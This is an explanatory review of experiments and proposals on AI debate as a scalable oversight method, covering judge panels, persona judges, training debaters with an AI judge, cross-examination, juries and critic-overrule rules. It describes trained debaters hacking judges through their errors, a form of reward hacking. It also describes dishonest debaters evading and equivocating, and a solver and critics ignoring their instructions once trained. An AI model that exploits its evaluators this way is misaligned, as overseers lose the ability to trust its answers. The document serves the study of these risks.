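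The experiment also made transfer unusually easy. Because the debaters had to argue from the general belief, an honest debater who mentioned Concorde had more or less answered the second question too. Debates on most subjects would help judges less with the next question.

### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 panels of three and calculated how each panel would have voted. The members of a panel had seen the same debate but never met. Weighting votes by confidence gave an accuracy of 65.3% (95% interval about 54 to 75%) and was right on only two more panels than a simple majority vote, so the result is little evidence that weighting helps.

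Panels that voted gained more than individual judges, about 19 points, but much of this comes from the arithmetic of majority voting, which made the panels less accurate than their members before the debate and more accurate afterwards. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, almost the same as the 62.5% that these panels achieved with a simple majority.

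Voting didn't solve the problem of panel members sharing a false belief. After the debate, weighted votes were right 86% of the time when most of the panel held the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most held the false one.

In another experiment, 127 people discussed a debate in online groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, with six people switching to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. The discussion raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 without making them more accurate.

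Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. They had already read one exchange between two opposing models, so a second may not have added much.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

If AI judges reacted as people do, researchers could test debate protocols much more cheaply. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants and had it judge debates in character. These persona judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

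The persona judges were more accurate than people but did not imitate them well. After debates, they agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated (0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30). GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%. A description of someone's beliefs was not enough to reproduce that person's mistakes, which researchers need to reproduce to learn how a debate will mislead people.

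Carro and colleagues found that AI judges also responded to debates differently from people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models with no assigned belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
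| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had few mistakes to correct. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

The small models lost accuracy partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant order bias when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

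To create mistaken AI judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. People who actually held the false belief reached 44.4% in the main experiment. However, the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that ignored a good argument may therefore have failed to respond to the evidence, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned belief.

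All these debates had one right answer and one wrong one, but real disagreements between AI systems may not. Elasky and Nakasako describe debates about programming problems in which both debaters had written faulty solutions. An AI judge reached the correct verdict in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think that when the judge sees two confident sides answering each other's objections, it concludes that one must be right.

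### Panels of identical models

AI panels are easy to assemble, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Carro and colleagues gave two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 the same general belief and a third copy the opposite one. The three read a debate, answered, and then discussed it. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

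Under this pressure, minority copies with the true belief gave in somewhat more often than those with the false belief (29.3% against 21.1%), though this difference could be chance. The accuracy of panels that had to agree fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for much of the drop. Without discussion, a majority vote among three copies was right 53.8% of the time. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three.

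In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, whereas in panels of seven copies of the same model it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the personas from that of the models. The researchers did not test simple voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether these panels need discussion at all.

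## Debaters trained to win, and protocols that tolerate judge errors

The debaters in the COVID-19 and technology experiments were ordinary language models instructed to argue for one side, and they received no reward for winning. When developers train debaters on verdicts, each debater learns to repeat whatever won, so a judge's bias that rarely affects the verdict with untrained debaters can come to decide most debates.

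Suppose one false argument in a hundred fools a particular judge. A debater who picks a false argument at random wins with it 1% of the time. A debater who can try a hundred false arguments has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 500 attempts the chance is over 99%. Training resembles this search, except that the debater reuses what it finds in later debates. After training, the judge faces one of the arguments that fool it in nearly every debate, even though it is no worse at judging any given argument.

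This is judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than a better answer. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training a model for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 50 of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a kind that they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers catch 55 of them. If training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 mistakes of the first kind and 40 of the second remain, and reviewers catch only about 28% of these. The model now makes fewer mistakes, but a review that finds no mistakes is weaker evidence that a given piece of work is sound.

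### Debate as an amplifier

When one debater finds a misleading argument, the opponent can search for a reply that exposes it, but whether the reply works depends on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias may end up judging fairly. But a judge with too much confirmation bias may accept misleading sources and reject every explanation of what is wrong with them. The best strategy with such a judge is to mislead, and debaters trained to win will learn to do so.

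This is why they suspect a threshold of judge ability, above which debate improves on the judge's own answers and below which it makes them worse. In *Safety at OpenAI*, slides for a talk that April, Irving (2019) called this threshold "mostly an educated guess" and added that people seem to be near it. He reasoned that life evolved for about four billion years before humans took over the world in the last 70,000, as if they had crossed a threshold in reasoning. If debate needs the same kind of reasoning, people may be only just good enough to judge it. This argument is weak because building a civilisation and judging a debate may need different abilities, and a species near the threshold could be on either side of it.

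Irving and Askell acknowledge that, besides varying between questions, the threshold could be a very wide range of ability in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. Irving also tried to derive the threshold from mathematical models of debate but reported that he had no satisfactory version.

He suggested measuring the safety margin by experiment instead. Researchers would use questions with known answers and reward debaters more for winning with a lie than for winning honestly, then increase the extra reward until honesty was no longer the better strategy. For example, if honest arguments win 80% of the time and lies win 20%, lying becomes the better strategy once its reward is more than four times as large. The larger the extra reward needed to reach that point, the more room there is for judges to be worse than expected.

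The amplifier picture also limits what experiments with untrained debaters can show. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in such an experiment only because nobody had practised lying. They think researchers should ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest. This is harder to establish, because there may be a better lying strategy that no debater has found.

### When both sides learn the same trick

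A persuasive style doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy, because the honest debater can use it as well. Suppose the odds that a judge picks the right answer in a plain debate are 2 to 1, and a style multiplies the odds in favour of whoever uses it. If both sides use it, then

odds of a right verdict = 2 × bonus for the true answer / bonus for the false answer

| Who uses the style | Bonus for the true answer | Bonus for the false answer | Odds of a right verdict | Chance of a right verdict |
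|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | none | 2 | 67% |
| Only the dishonest side | none | 1.5 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Both sides | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 67% |
| Both sides | 1.2 | 3 | 0.8 | 44% |

If the bonus is the same for every argument, it cancels out and the honest side keeps its lead. A larger bonus for false answers shrinks that lead, and reverses it once the bonus is more than twice the one for true answers.

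If the debaters learn ten tricks that each help the false answer 10% more than the true one, the odds of a correct judgment fall from 2 to 2 / 1.1¹⁰, or 0.77, and the judge is right 44% of the time. If each trick helps the true answer 10% more, the odds rise to 5.2 and the judge is right 84% of the time. The same amount of training can therefore make debate much better or much worse depending on a slight tendency in the judge, as the amplifier picture predicts.

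The evidence so far is indirect, but it looks more like an equal bonus. Liu and colleagues estimated a single bonus for whichever side used a rhetorical style, and only one side used it in each debate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in conversations with AI, and the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were no better at resisting false arguments than true ones. None of these experiments used trained debaters on both sides, so none measured the ratio that matters here.

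Even an equal bonus can shrink the honest side's lead from 2 towards 1, because when both sides pad their arguments, the judge may overlook the one point that would have settled the question. A trick may also work better for one role than the other. In some protocols, one debater always defends an answer and the other always attacks it. If judges are too easily impressed by attacks, the attacker wins whether or not the answer is right, and the defender can no longer learn from the verdicts how to improve.

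### Training with an AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models with debate at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The judge got about 67% of the problems right when solving them itself. The solver's accuracy began slightly below this level and soon passed it. The judge did not change during training, so the solver could keep exploiting any weakness it found.

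In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique from a copy of the solver's model, which was trained alongside the solver. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so if the solver got six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

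| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers, but that is a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on debate keeping accuracy near its peak through much more training, whereas in the baseline, accuracy fell while the solver's reward kept rising. This matters because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

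The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed stable for much longer with debate than in the baseline, where it fell steadily. The researchers tracked correlation because a judge that approves everything can look accurate when most solutions are correct.

Trained debaters also learned to exploit judges in preliminary runs of this project and in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept their game balanced, but a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in so little space.

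Debate apparently helps only if the critic keeps learning. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not train, debate did no better than the baseline. Two remedies without a critic did worse: showing the judge two solutions to compare, and making the solver set out numbered steps.

Rewards affected the debaters' behaviour more than instructions did. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way and rarely conceded. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. In mathematics, a correct answer is often the easiest to defend. A developer therefore can't make debaters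 honest just by telling them to be, because what they learn depends on which behaviour the judge rewards.

Another test casts some doubt on the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The researchers gave the critic's model fixed solutions and trained it with the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

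They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The solver hacked this judge faster, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored most of the lost accuracy, whereas the reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. This is some evidence that debate can compensate for a weak judge, at least when the answer is a number that can be calculated. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot on questions of value or safety, which have no such answer. Their judge was also a model similar to the debaters, and a person would have different weaknesses.

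### Do weak judges give good rewards?

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weaker model's verdicts on a stronger model's answers would be accurate rewards for training, but they did not train any models. They compared open consultancy, which has no critic, with proposer-critic debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge.

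Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This improvement is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

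In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same work, recommends testing for both conditions before using debate to reward a model on new tasks. The hypothesis that debate needs both conditions is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could explain part of the difference.

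Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies made no measurable difference. The result also depends heavily on the protocol. In earlier work by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers, without any arguments, did as well or better. Choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than consultancy on logic puzzles, which weakly suggests that trained debaters would do better.

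### Cross-examination

Word limits restrict debaters but don't make the judge better at finding the flaw in an argument. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, tried to design rules that would give honest debaters a systematic advantage. They had people debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

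Free-form debates fell short of this, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, so that the last round would be decided by a narrow point. This created a new problem, because a 250-character claim can often mean more than one thing.

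Suppose the dishonest debater says that the ice cube "displaces less water because of the bubble". The claim is true if "less" means less than a solid cube of the same size would displace, and false if it means less than the cube's own weight in water. The debater can use the false meaning to reach a conclusion, then retreat to the true one when the opponent objects.

Cross-examination prevents this retreat. The opponent questions a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose its answer to suit what happens later. If it picks the meaning that makes the claim true, the conclusion no longer follows, and if it picks the false one, the opponent can attack it directly. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the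 judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

Developers can copy an AI system's state exactly, while people can only approximate this, for example by debating in teams of two. In theory, the rule extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Barnes and colleagues thought the rule also helped in practice, based mainly on their own trial debates.

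Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw is. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. If the opponent has time to check only 50 steps, they have a 5% chance of finding the mistake. The rules let an argument stand if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

A judge can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an opponent's failure to find a flaw should count in an argument's favour. If the opponent would find an existing flaw 90% of the time, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10 in favour of the argument, and a judge who thought the argument 50% likely to be sound should raise that to 91%. If the opponent would find the flaw only 5% of the time, the ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, and the judge should raise it only to 51%. The judge therefore needs to know how good the opponent is at finding flaws, but Irving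 pointed out in his 2019 talk that the debate may contain no evidence of this.

### Diverse juries

Another way to tolerate error is to use judges with different weaknesses, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata took up in 2026. This should make judge hacking harder because a winning argument has to fool most of the jury. Suppose, as before, that one false argument in a hundred fools any given judge, but that each of three judges falls for different ones, independently of the others. Only about 3 false arguments in 10,000 would then fool at least two of them. A debater who can try a hundred false arguments has a 3% chance of finding one that wins, down from 63% with a single judge. But a debater trained long enough to try 10,000 has a 95% chance.

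Real AI judges are also much less independent than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors left a panel of different AI models less accurate than its best member. By the formula for effective panel size in the section on voting, nine judges are worth only two independent ones if the correlation between them is about 0.44. An earlier experiment, described in the same paper, found that panels of small, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets, so the advantage of a jury depends on which models are in it and what the alternative is.

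How a jury combines its scores also matters. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on panels of AI judges, proves that one corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average without limit, and proposes a more robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. The median illustrates the idea. If eight judges give an answer 7 points and a ninth gives it 1,000, the mean is about 117 and the median is still 7. But the median doesn't protect against an argument that fools five of the nine judges, which is the kind a trained debater would look for.

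### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Juries and cross-examination make errors less likely, but some will remain. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a very large computation that consults people at many points. If people's systematic errors would make the full computation give a wrong result, even a perfect shortcut would give the same wrong result. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, he therefore proposes a rule that lets debate tolerate some wrong answers from the judge.

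The rule starts from an assumption about the judge:

P(the judge is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, for a question *x* drawn from a distribution *μ*

The protocol assumes that the judge gets at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to know which ones. One debater argues for a claim and the other, the critic, tries to defeat it. The critic may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of those in *μ* and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both debaters play perfectly, the first can win only with an argument that would survive any such replacement.

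Suppose there are 20 equally likely questions and ε is 5%, so the critic can replace one answer. A claim that rests on a single answer fails, because the critic can replace it. A claim that needs a majority of three independent answers survives if the judge supports it on all three, since one replacement still leaves two in favour. If ε is 10%, the critic can replace two answers, and the claim needs supporting answers to five separate questions. Asking the same question three times doesn't help, because a critic who chooses that question controls the answer every time.

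This protects against the judge's real errors because the critic could use the allowance to correct exactly those answers. An argument that wins under every permitted replacement wins under that one too, so it would have won before a judge who made no mistakes. But some true claims lose. If only one question bears on a claim, the honest debater can't win, even when the judge would have answered that question correctly.

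The critic's choice has to cover every question that might come up, and the list could be too long to write down. Irving's solution, borrowed from cross-examination, is to save a copy of the critic at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the protocol asks a fresh copy whether to overrule the answer. It also tests the copy on randomly drawn questions to check whether it stays within its allowance. But the copy has to work out its whole strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving also says it is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

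### Which questions, and how many errors?

The first difficulty is that ε depends on which questions the judge is asked. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally face, from the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 500 of 10,000 ordinary questions, or 5%. Debaters who train against this judge may learn to steer nearly every debate to those 500, and the judge would then be wrong almost every time.

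Both distributions have drawbacks. If the critic's allowance is 5% of ordinary questions, the critic can overrule the judge on all 500. This prevents the errors, but an honest debater also loses any debate that ends on one of those questions. If the allowance is 5% of the questions that debates actually reach, it covers only a small part of the judge's errors. Irving notes that developers can observe this second distribution by watching trained debaters, but may not know the natural one. In both cases, the claim that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε remains an assumption.

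Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, asked how anyone could check that assumption. Researchers want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know, so they have nothing to compare the judge's answers with. Irving replied that on some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and researchers could compare the judge's answers with those if they know the distribution. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

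The first reply can work only where extra effort reveals the judge's mistakes. Suppose an expert team reviews 400 of a judge's answers and disagrees with 12, or 3%. If the team is always right, the judge's true error rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. But if the team shares a bias with the judge, it will not catch the resulting errors, so the true rate could be much higher. The second reply is to find the largest ε a developer can tolerate, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

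Wei Dai also doubted that many claims would survive the rule. He gave the example of a debate over whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the critic could replace every relevant answer and stay within the allowance. Irving did not address this example in his response. The example suggests that the rule is most useful for claims supported by many different kinds of question, and least useful for narrow technical ones.

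Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to treating the error rate as a fixed number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or lack the relevant knowledge, and someone who manipulates them can make those mistakes predictable. Researchers who measure the error rate before training the debaters may therefore underestimate how often a judge will err afterward, and they would have to measure it again as the debaters improve.

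A judge who answers each question well can still combine the answers wrongly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that debate breaks a claim into deductive steps, while judging whether an AI system is safe requires combining many uncertain findings that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that a system is dangerous. If the studies are independent, they divide the odds by 1,024. If they all repeat the same evidence, they divide the odds by only 2. A critic who can overrule one answer in twenty could reject a single study, but the judge would still have to work out how much the other nine overlap.
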